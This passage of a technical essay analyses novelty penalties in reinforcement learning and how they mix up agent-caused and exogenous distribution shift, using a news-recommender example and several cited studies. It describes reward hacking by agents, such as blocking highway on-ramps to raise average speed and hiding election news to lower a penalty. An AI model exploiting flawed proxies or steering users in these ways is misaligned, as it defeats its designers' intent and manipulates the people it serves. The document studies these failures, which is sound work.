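# Separating agent-caused from exogenous distribution shift in novelty penalties

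## What a novelty penalty measures

A novelty penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far current conditions differ from a reference, usually the training conditions. It comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward over time. Designers add the penalty to keep the agent in familiar conditions, because a reward that works well there can fail badly in unfamiliar ones. But conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, and in its simplest form the penalty lowers the agent's reward for those changes too.

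### Why a reward stops being reliable

People can rarely specify exactly what they want from a machine, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with the real goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually have a typical range of behaviour in mind and choose a proxy that captures the goal within it. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The real goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. As long as people drive normally, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But an agent that maximizes average speed uses its cars to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the cars on the ramps stand still and their commutes become arbitrarily long. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so nothing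 in ordinary traffic showed that average speed could rise while commutes got longer.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as reasonable, relative to a base policy such as ordinary human driving, if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Any correlation coefficient $r$ above zero is enough. The proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount over situations and actions that the base policy never produces.

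Rewards learned from human judgement have the same limit. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's ratings of sample answers and then optimize the language model against it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that the language model gradually produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and that the scores may then be miscalibrated or easier to exploit. The agent's own learning creates this novelty. A population's preferences may also move away from those a fixed reward model learned. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists shifts in culture, task and expertise as reasons, along with prolonged interaction with the system itself. Only the last of these causes lies in the system, but the reward model degrades in every case.

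### The penalized objective

In its general form the agent's task becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\tilde R)\;-\;\beta\, d\big(P_{\text{now}},\,P_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the proxy reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. $P_{\text{now}}$ describes present conditions and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution. The distance $d$ is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge, and the weight $\beta \ge 0$ sets how heavily the distance is penalized. At $\beta = 0$ the agent optimizes only the proxy, while at a very high $\beta$ it stays with the reference even if the reference is flawed. There may be no good value in between. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports gridworld cases in which no weight ranked the truly better policy above both the cautious policy and the one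 that exploited the proxy.

Most of the design work lies in the choice of $d$. An early approach has no explicit distance at all. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about the reward she meant. In their example, a designer builds a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths while keeping off the grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she never thinks of it, and after deployment the robot meets some. Suppose the reward of a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where the features record how much of each terrain the route crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the routes those weights produce on the training map. The method assumes that a designer whose true weights are $w^*$ writes $\tilde w$ with probability

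$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\kappa\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\kappa$ expresses how good she is at designing rewards. (The original uses $\beta$ for this quantity.) Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over what she may have meant. Since no training route crosses lava, the lava weight has no effect on this probability, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw her reward.

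The robot next draws a set of candidate weights from that distribution and picks the route whose worst-case reward is highest. Rewards need a point of comparison for this to make sense, because otherwise the choice depends on where the feature scale happens to have its zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average training features $\tilde\phi$ worked best in their pilot comparison. With that choice, a line of algebra brings out the penalty:

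$$\min_{w}\, w^\top\big(\phi(\xi)-\tilde\phi\big)\;=\;\tilde w^\top\big(\phi(\xi)-\tilde\phi\big)\;-\;\max_{w}\,(\tilde w-w)^\top\big(\phi(\xi)-\tilde\phi\big).$$

The first term on the right is the proxy reward, up to a constant. The second is zero when the route's features match those in training. It grows as the features differ, but only in directions where some candidate assigns the route a lower reward than the proxy does. Lava therefore gets a large penalty, while a somewhat different mix of dirt and grass may get only a small one. In simulation, the robot mostly avoided lava that its designer had forgotten to penalize, though it did less well when its only information about the terrain came from a classifier's labels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such a robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

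A second kind of distance compares what two policies do in the same situation. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, between the agent's action probabilities and those of the base policy it started from, summed over the situations the agent meets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes penalizing this divergence as the most common way to keep a proxy accurate when designers built it on samples from an initial policy, but notes that the penalty limits how much the agent can learn. The divergence can also stay small while outcomes change a lot, as Laidlaw and colleagues show with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The agent learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each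 step. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range.

They prefer to compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of situations and actions that it produces over time:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb 1\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big],$$

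where $\gamma$, a number below one, discounts the future. The insulin agent's occupancy measure differs sharply from the base policy's, because it contains glucose levels that the base policy hardly ever produced. As the distance between the two measures Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\big[\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}-1\big]$, which rises steeply for situations that were rare under the base policy. They can then prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy. Let $G$ be the agent's gain over the base policy in true reward, divided by $\sigma_R$, and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Then

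$$r\,G\;\ge\;\tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. The bound holds for any policy that keeps to situations and actions the base policy sometimes produces. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up, but the agent may not be able to make it positive. With $d=\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the bound also suggests a penalty weight of $\beta=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

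This result assumes that both occupancy measures come from the same environment, with the same rules for how one situation leads to the next. Any difference between them must therefore come from the policy. A designer who uses last year's logs as the reference for this year's can't make that assumption, because the environment may have changed in the meantime.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

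Statisticians commonly describe changes in data by factoring the joint distribution as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is what a system encounters and $y$ is the outcome. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, and concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates both with content recommendation. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract users with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and this change in the user base is a covariate shift. Users who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more credible afterwards, and so are presumably more interested in such stories, which is a concept shift.

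The second kind, concept shift, is harder to measure. A change in who uses a service can be detected from the inputs alone, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that detecting concept shift requires labelled outcomes. The usual measure averages, over inputs, the gap between the old and new relation of input to outcome. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that this average can take any value when some inputs never occurred in training, because the old relation is not determined for them. They instead use optimal transport to pair each new input with old ones, mostly nearby, and compare outcomes across the pairs. This makes the measure well defined, but for a user unlike anyone in the training data, it relies on a comparison with users who differ from them.

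Neither term refers to causes. Krueger and colleagues draw that line separately. They use "auto-induced" for shift that an algorithm's own behaviour brings about, and contrast it with shift that would happen even if the algorithm were absent, such as the snowy roads that a crash-prediction system meets after training on summer data. The first is agent-caused shift and the second exogenous shift, and a precise test for telling them apart takes some work. The two distinctions cut across each other, as a news service shows:

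| | Exogenous | Agent-caused |
|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | An election brings in new readers who follow politics | Readers who dislike politics leave because the feed is full of it |
| **Concept shift** | An election makes an existing reader click on more politics | Months of promoted politics give an existing reader a taste for it |

### A news recommender over one year

Suppose a news app uses a recommender to choose the stories in each user's feed. Users spend 20% of their reading time on politics during training and 35% a year later. During that year, the country held an election, some users left and others joined, and the feed promoted politics.

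The figures are invented, but each of these influences is realistic. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 raised the political share of users' feeds by 15.5% in the first year and by 22.1% by the fourth. On a base of 20%, these relative increases would be roughly three and four percentage points. A recommender can also reduce political content. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports that during the 2022 US midterms, Twitter's algorithmic feed cut election content for left-leaning accounts from 30.5% to 24.9% of posts, and it found no effect for other accounts. Both results concern what people saw, which may differ from what they chose to read.

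People's interests also change without a feed's influence. In *Personalized News Recommendation Based on Click Behavior*, Liu, Pedersen and Dolan (2010) built a Google News recommender that predicted a reader's current interests from both the reader's own clicks and the news trend visible in the activity of a group of users. Considered judgements change too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people, over at least three sessions within about two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When people saw the same pair again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, with no recommender involved. Some of that was noise and some may have been real reconsideration, but a penalty on changed answers would penalize both.

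A novelty penalty on the share of politics could measure the shift from 0.20 to 0.35 as a plain difference, which is 0.15. The KL divergence from the training split between politics and everything else is about 0.06, and the chi-squared divergence is about 0.14. All three depend only on the two shares, so the penalty is the same whether the feed or the election caused the whole shift.

More detailed data help only in part. Suppose that in training a quarter of the readers were keen on politics and spent 50% of their reading time on it, while the rest spent 10%, for 20% overall. If keen readers grow to 62.5% of the user base and nobody's habits change, the total rises to 35% through covariate shift alone. It also rises to 35% if the user base stays the same and every reader's share increases by 15 points, which is concept shift alone. Logs of who reads what are enough to distinguish these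 two cases. They don't show whether the keen readers joined because of the election or because the feed was full of politics, or which of the two changed the habits of those who stayed.

A penalty on the recommender's own choices would ignore changes in readers that the recommender did not cause, such as those caused by the election. But it would penalize the promotion of stories and not its effect on readers. As with the insulin pump, it could therefore miss a large change in what people read if that change built up from a slight tilt in each day's feed.

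A reward designed when readers gave politics 20% of their time may misjudge readers who give it 35%, whatever caused the change. This is a reason to penalize the full 15-point shift, but it is a better reason to distrust the reward, and perhaps retrain it, than to penalize the recommender for the effects of an election. Such a penalty also treats a change in readers' interests as a fault in itself. Krueger and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to prevent changes in people's preferences that come about naturally, for instance through good arguments or evidence.

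How much of the 15-point increase the penalty should count depends on $x$, the percentage share of politics that readers would have reached under a feed that did not promote it. The promotion added $(35-x)$ points, and the other $(x-20)$ would have come anyway. The logs contain the 20 and the 35, but not $x$.

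## How exogenous change distorts a penalty

Exogenous change does harm when it alters the difference in penalty between policies, which it can do under most common distances. If the election added the same amount to the penalty whatever the recommender did, it would lower every policy's score equally without changing their ranking, and not knowing $x$ would matter little.

### A cost that no policy can change

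Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the harmless case. They split the state of the environment into two parts. Call them $u$, the outside conditions, such as the political calendar, and $z$, everything else, such as what readers click on. Outside conditions may influence the rest, but neither the agent's action $a$ nor $z$ may influence them:

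$$P(u',z'\mid u,z,a)=P(u'\mid u)\,P(z'\mid u,z,a).$$

Suppose the reward is the sum of an outside term, which depends only on the outside state $u$, and a second term that may depend on everything. A penalty $\beta g(u)$ for unfamiliar outside conditions belongs to the outside term. At the last step, $g(u)$ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest total. One step earlier, the expected future penalty is also the same for every action, because the probabilities of the next outside state $u'$ don't depend on the action. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so any policy that is optimal without the outside term is also optimal with it.

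The term can still slow learning, because the agent has to infer from noisy totals which actions help. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network whose reward counts the users with poor bandwidth, which depends heavily on how many customers are around and where. Their bound on the number of trials sufficient to estimate a policy's value to a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of the total reward. Adding an outside penalty that is uncorrelated with the rest of the reward and has three times its variance therefore quadruples the bound. This is a reason to remove the term even when it does not affect which policy is best.

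### When the two shifts multiply

The proof works only if the penalty from exogenous change is a separate term in a sum. Only some distances between distributions split up this way.

Take one variable that only the outside world affects and one that the agent affects, and suppose they are independent of each other, both now and in the reference. KL divergence then adds, a rule that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for any number of independent factors:

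$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_u\otimes P_z\,\|\,Q_u\otimes Q_z)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_u\|Q_u)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_z\|Q_z).$$

$P$ stands for the present and $Q$ for the reference. The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so a KL penalty ranks policies as if the outside shift had not happened.

In practice, what readers do usually depends on what is going on in the world. If the two variables are independent in the reference but not now, a chain rule given in *De Finetti-Style Results for Wishart Matrices* (2021) still splits the divergence in two:

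$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_u\|Q_u)+\mathbb E_{u\sim P_u}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{z\mid u}\|Q_z)\big].$$

The agent's term is now an average over present outside conditions, so those conditions can change the ranking. Suppose recommender A departs from the reference only in election weeks, with a penalty of 0.5, and recommender B only in quiet weeks, with a penalty of 0.2. If one week in ten is an election week, A's average penalty is 0.05 and B's is 0.18. If six weeks in ten are election weeks, A's is 0.30 and B's is 0.08. Whether this is a distortion is debatable, since A does depart from its reference more often in an election year.

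Chi-squared divergence behaves differently even when the variables are independent. *Variational Inference via χ-Upper Bound Minimization* (2016) works out that the integral of $p^2/q$ over two independent variables is the product of the two separate integrals. Since that integral equals $1+\chi^2$,

$$1+\chi^2_{\text{total}}=(1+\chi^2_u)(1+\chi^2_z).$$

Suppose the outside shift is $\chi^2_u=3$ and the agent's shift is 0.5. The total is $4\times1.5-1=5$. Without the agent's shift it would have been 3, so the agent's shift adds 2 to the penalty, whereas in an unchanged world it would have added 0.5. In general, an outside shift multiplies the penalty for the agent's own shift by $1+\chi^2_u$. With a penalty weight of 1, a policy that causes this shift and gains 1 in proxy reward has a net gain of 0.5 in the unchanged world. After the outside shift it has a net loss of 1, so the agent would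 reject an improvement because of a change it did not cause.

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues uses the square root of $\chi^2$, which gives the opposite error with the same numbers. The agent's shift now adds $\sqrt5-\sqrt3\approx0.50$ to the penalty instead of $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. A policy that gains 0.6 would fail the test in the unchanged world and pass it after the outside shift. As the outside shift grows further, the added penalty rises again, reaching 0.71 when the outside shift is 8 and 0.92 when it is 15. A designer who does not know the size of the outside shift can't tell whether the penalty is too strict or too lax.

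Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, show how far this problem extends. An f-divergence is a distance that averages some convex function $f$ of the ratio $p/q$ over the reference. KL and chi-squared are both of this kind. Cruz and colleagues prove that if the total over two independent variables depends only on the two separate divergences $d_1$ and $d_2$, it must have the form

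$$d_1+d_2+\gamma\,d_1d_2,$$

with a constant $\gamma$ that belongs to the divergence. It is 0 for KL and 1 for chi-squared. Their list of the divergences that qualify implies that only KL, KL with its arguments swapped, and weighted sums of the two add exactly. For the rest, the cost of the agent's shift depends on how much the world has changed, or else no formula in the two separate values exists at all, as with total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event.

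### Thresholds, ceilings and dates that never recur

Designers also make penalties non-additive on purpose. Suppose the news app's penalty ignores the first ten points of change in the share of politics and counts only the excess. In a quiet year, promotion that raises the share by five points adds nothing to the penalty. If an election has already raised the share by ten points, the same promotion adds five. With a ceiling that stops the penalty from growing past ten points, the effect is reversed, and the promotion adds five in the quiet year and nothing after the election.

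Some distances are bounded by definition. Total variation can't exceed 1. The Hellinger divergence of order one half, a multiple of the better-known squared Hellinger distance, can't exceed 2 and has $\gamma = -\tfrac12$. By the formula above, an outside shift of 1 then halves the penalty added by the agent's shift, and an outside shift of 2 reduces it to zero.

Designers also cap penalties for practical reasons. Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the penalty term at each step because it sometimes grew large enough to cause numerical errors, and their training runs did not finish without a limit. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed little in their simulators, but those simulators contained no exogenous shift. A large exogenous shift could push the term to its limit in every situation the agent might reach, and the agent's choices would then no longer affect the term.

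The passage of time alone can cause the most extreme exogenous shift. If each record carries a date and the reference consists of last year's records, no record from this year matches the reference. For values absent from the reference, the definition that Cruz and colleagues use adds a term equal to their present probability times the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For KL and chi-squared that limit is infinite, so every policy has an infinite penalty and the penalty no longer ranks them. Swapping the arguments of KL does not help, because the swapped version is infinite when reference values stop occurring, as last year's dates have. Total variation stays finite but equals its maximum of 1 for every policy.

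A common fix is to give unseen values a small probability in the reference, say one in a thousand. If every present record has the same new value, its KL divergence is then $\log 1000\approx6.9$, which only adds a harmless constant if the variables are independent. Its chi-squared divergence is 999, which makes the penalty for the agent's own shift a thousand times what it should be. Deleting the date from the data works better, but a new candidate's name or a story about last week's debate identifies the year just as well. To delete everything of this kind, a designer must first decide which variables the agent can't influence. The alternative is to compare the agent's variables only with reference cases that had similar outside conditions.

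### Paying the agent to undo an outside change

The split into $u$ and $z$ fails if the election and the feed change the same variable, as they do with the share of politics. KL divergence is then no longer additive. In a quiet year, promotion that adds five percentage points takes the share from 20% to 25% and raises the divergence from zero to 0.007. If the election has already brought the share to 30%, the same promotion raises the divergence from 0.028 to 0.061, an increase more than four times as large.

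A penalty on the plain difference avoids this, because each point of promotion adds one point to the penalty whether the share starts at 20% or 30%. But it has another fault, which it shares with every distance that is zero at the reference. After the election has raised the share to 30%, the penalty is ten points before the recommender has done anything, and the recommender can remove all ten by hiding political stories until the share is back at 20%. The same amount of suppression would have added ten points in the quiet year. Readers who wanted election news don't get it, and the penalty has rewarded the kind of steering it was supposed to discourage. Gridworld tests of side-effect penalties check for this interference.

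Whether the recommender suppresses election news depends on how much proxy reward it would lose. If readers click on election news a lot, hiding it lowers the proxy reward, and a small penalty weight won't make up for the loss. A designer who raises the weight to restrain promotion also strengthens the incentive to suppress. That incentive grows with the size of the outside change, since there is more to gain from reversing it. With KL or chi-squared, the first percentage points of suppression reduce the penalty the most, because both distances grow faster the further the share is from the reference.

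### What the experiments on occupancy penalties tested

The strongest experimental case for penalizing conditions rather than actions comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who tested such a penalty in four simulated tasks: traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. In a fifth task, training a chatbot, each episode has only one step, so the two kinds of penalty coincide. Each task had a proxy reward with a known flaw. The pandemic proxy, for example, left out the political damage from some decisions, and the tomato proxy rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looked watered.

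The base policies were ones a designer might plausibly have. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the traffic policy to imitate a standard model of human driving, the insulin policy to imitate an existing dosing controller, and the pandemic policy to imitate a mix of hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used. The chatbot's base policy was an ordinary fine-tuned language model. The gridworld's base policy had learned from the true reward but took a random action 10% of the time, which left some room for improvement.

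The true reward then came out as follows (higher is better; each figure is the median of five training runs, with the best weight and the best variant of each kind of penalty):

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
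| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same |

The agent did worse than the base policy in every task without a penalty, and better in every task with an occupancy penalty. In the insulin task, the occupancy penalty brought it close to the −43.4 reached by an agent trained on the true reward. Penalties on actions helped little or not at all in the insulin and pandemic tasks.

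None of these tasks included exogenous shift between the reference and the present. An occupancy penalty needs the ratio between two distributions whose formulas are unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore computed the ratio from the output of a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the agent's experience from the base policy's. In every round of training, they collected fresh experience from both policies in the same simulator, so any randomness in the simulated traffic affected both equally and could not be counted as novelty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, also defines distance between the occupancy measures of two policies.

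The results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. In the traffic task, the best weight gave a true reward of −1.15 thousand. With half that weight, the median was still −1.35 thousand, but the standard deviation across runs rose to about 30 thousand. With a quarter of it, the median fell to −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as with no penalty. An outside shift can have an effect similar to lowering the weight. Under the square root of chi-squared, an independent outside shift of 1 reduces the penalty added by an agent-caused shift of 0.5 from 0.71 to 0.41, roughly as cutting the weight by 40% would. A weight tuned in a stable simulator could therefore be too low in a changing world, though nobody has tested this in these tasks.

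In some settings no weight works even in a stable world. The test behind this finding, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies in each of four gridworlds. A cautious policy had stopped learning after practice in a version of the gridworld without the loophole, and served as the reference. An exploiting policy had learned from the flawed reward, and an ideal policy from the true one. Write $J_C$, $J_E$ and $J_I$ for their proxy rewards, and $D_E$ and $D_I$ for the distances of the exploiting and ideal policies from the cautious one. For the ideal policy to score highest, the weight $\beta$ must satisfy

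$$\beta D_I<J_I-J_C\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\,(D_E-D_I)>J_E-J_I.$$

Under the first condition, the penalty must not outweigh the ideal policy's gain over the cautious one. Under the second, it must outweigh the exploiting policy's gain over the ideal one. No positive weight can satisfy the second condition if the exploiting policy earns more proxy reward than the ideal policy and is also closer to the reference.

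The test covered four gridworlds with ten training runs each, two distances (KL and the square root of chi-squared) and two ways of adding some randomness to the policies' choices. In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a workable weight. These nine included all four combinations for a gridworld where diamonds are worth one point and rocks minus one, but a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to ten. Another gridworld, in which a supervisor is sometimes absent, had a workable weight in every run under one kind of randomness and in about half the runs under the other.

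These figures support a rival method. The test also ranks only three given policies, so it does not show what an agent would find if it optimized the penalized reward directly. The figures are compatible with the good results in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato gridworld, where the base policy had been trained on the true reward and was already close to good behaviour. An occupancy penalty needs a reference from which the desired behaviour is easier to reach than the exploit.

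This test did not vary outside conditions either, but we can work out the effect of an outside shift from its two inequalities. We assume that the outside variables are independent of what the policies do and don't affect the rewards. Under KL, an outside shift adds the same amount to all three distances, so the limits on $\beta$ don't change. Under plain chi-squared, an outside shift of 3 divides both limits by four. A range of workable weights from 0.4 to 2 becomes 0.1 to 0.5, so workable weights still exist, but a designer who chose a weight of 1 is now using twice the maximum.

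### What exemption gives up

The exogenous part of a penalty can be useful, even though the problems above make it look like an error to remove. The reward may be inaccurate for this year's readers whether the agent or the election changed them, so a penalty that exempts changes caused by the election loses a warning that the designer had reason to want.

A step in the proof of Laidlaw and colleagues gives this objection a precise form. Let $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ be the proxy and the true reward, each rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference. Then for any distribution $\mu$ that keeps to situations and actions found in the reference,

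$$\big|\,\mathbb E_\mu[\tilde Z-rZ]\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

They use it for two policies in one environment, but it is an instance of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so it holds for any two distributions, whatever made them differ. The only other requirement is that the true reward for a given situation and action has not changed. With a correlation of 0.8 and an exogenous shift of 3, the right-hand side is about 1.04, so the proxy could be wrong by about one standard deviation even for a recommender that behaves exactly as it did in training. A penalty that exempts exogenous shift would be zero for that recommender.

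The multiplication under chi-squared penalizes the agent's own departures more when the world is already unfamiliar, which looks desirable from this point of view. But the size of the increase comes from the algebra of the distance, not from any estimate of how much worse the reward has become. Taking the square root turns the increase into a decrease for moderate shifts.

A penalty cannot deter change that the agent did not cause. When the election contributes a separate term to the penalty, as it does with KL divergence and independent variables, that term has no effect on the agent's choice, so keeping it adds no caution. Otherwise, the election either changes the penalty on the agent's own behaviour by an arbitrary factor or gives the agent an incentive to reverse the election's influence. Doubt about the reward is a reason to re-estimate it, or to leave decisions to people until someone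 has done so.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This indicates what re-estimation would achieve. Suppose the news app's operator runs the old feed again during the election year, collects ratings from current readers and refits the reward. Election-year conditions then become the reference, and the election no longer adds to the distance.

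A penalty that exempts an outside change can still count what the agent does in response. If a volcano spreads lava over the map of the robot in *Inverse Reward Design*, the lava is exogenous, but the robot chooses whether to drive across it. The penalty can exclude the lava and still count the crossing, provided another route was available.

The reply has weaknesses. New ratings take time to collect, and the feed needs a fallback in the meantime, perhaps chronological order. If people take over whenever the total distance gets too large, and each takeover reduces the agent's reward, the agent again has a reason to cancel outside changes. Re-estimation can also hide the shift that the penalty was meant to discourage. Readers who developed a taste for politics from months of promoted stories would be among those rating this year's feed, and the refitted reward would treat that taste as normal.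 Before the operator makes a 35% share of politics the new reference, someone has to work out how much of the increase the feed caused.

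## When a shift counts as caused by the agent

Not all definitions of agent-caused shift explicitly compare what happened with what would have happened in the same year under a different feed.

### The distribution map

Krueger and colleagues count a shift as auto-induced if it would not have happened without the algorithm. This test is enough when a shift has only one cause, as with snow on the roads, but it doesn't determine how to divide the news app's 15 points between the feed and the election.

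*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more exact tool, the distribution map, for studying models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The distribution map $\mathcal D$ takes a model's parameters $\theta$ to the distribution of data $\mathcal D(\theta)$ that results from deploying the model. In causal terms, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution that results from an intervention that sets the parameters to $\theta$ and lets the rest of the world respond.

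One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the coin then lands heads with probability

$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X.$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias that exists without any forecast, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. When $\mu=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $X=1$, a model with $\theta=0$ leaves the chance of heads at 70%, and a model with $\theta=0.25$ raises it to 72.5%. The second model therefore causes a shift of 2.5 percentage points relative to the first.

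The value 0.25 also gives the model its lowest average squared error. The model forecasts 75% for a coin that lands heads 72.5% of the time, which is slightly wrong, but making the coin more lopsided makes it easier to predict, and this lowers the average error by more than the wrong forecast raises it. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field that grew out of the original paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. A model that retrains on current data until it stops changing ends up at $\theta\approx0.22$, and it too shifts the chance of heads, by 2.2 percentage points. The definition counts both shifts because it concerns what a model causes, not whether the model gains from it.

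The map leaves out exogenous change. Perdomo and colleagues require the map to stay fixed, so that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. Under that assumption, comparing the data before and after deployment is enough to find the model's effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that real data change for many other reasons. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that in the basic map the environment also reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed. A taste for politics that readers acquire over months of promoted stories doesn't fit this assumption, though later versions of the framework allow for such history.

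### Shifts with two sources

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift, or change in data over time, performative if one or more deployed models cause it and intrinsic if anything else does. Both can occur at once, and ordinary drift detectors can't tell them apart. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates the distinction with hospitals. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses a predictive model, so this shift is exogenous. If a triage model alters which patients arrive, the result is agent-caused covariate shift. If a model's warnings lead staff to prevent likely readmissions, patients with the same characteristics return less often, which is agent-caused concept shift.

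A formula for both sources needs a date as well as a model. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) uses a distribution $\mathcal D(t,x)$ that depends on the time $t$ and the current decision $x$, without saying how the two combine. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, observe that shift in practice rarely comes from the model alone, and they propose a specific form:

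$$\mathcal D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t.$$

$P_t$ is an outside distribution that the model can't influence, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is its weight. This form makes attribution easy as long as $\alpha_t$ stays constant, because replacing one model with another then changes the data by the same amount whatever happens to $P_t$.

### Same date, different policy

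In general, suppose $P_t^{\pi}$ is the distribution of data at date $t$ if the agent has followed policy $\pi$ up to then, and $\pi'$ is some other policy. The agent-caused shift relative to $\pi'$ is the difference between $P_t^{\pi}$ and $P_t^{\pi'}$. The exogenous shift relative to $\pi'$ is the difference between $P_t^{\pi'}$ and the reference distribution $P_{\text{ref}}$. For the news app, $\pi$ is the feed that promoted politics and $\pi'$ is a feed that did not, over the same year with the same election. Comparing with the training data instead would attribute all 15 points to the feed.

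A penalty on agent-caused shift therefore replaces the fixed reference with a moving one:

$$\beta\,d\big(P_t^{\pi},\,P_t^{\pi'}\big).$$

This avoids two of the faults of a fixed reference. Records in both distributions carry this year's dates, so the date alone no longer makes the distance infinite. Undoing the election's influence also no longer lowers the penalty. If the political share would have reached 24% without promotion, hiding political stories until it is back at 20% adds four points to the penalty.

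Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, apply the same kind of comparison to individuals. For each participant $u$ they take the actual data $z(u)$ and the data $z_f(u)$ that would have resulted if the firm had taken action $f$ at a given point in time. A firm's performative power is

$$\sup_{f}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{dist}(z(u),z_f(u))\big],$$

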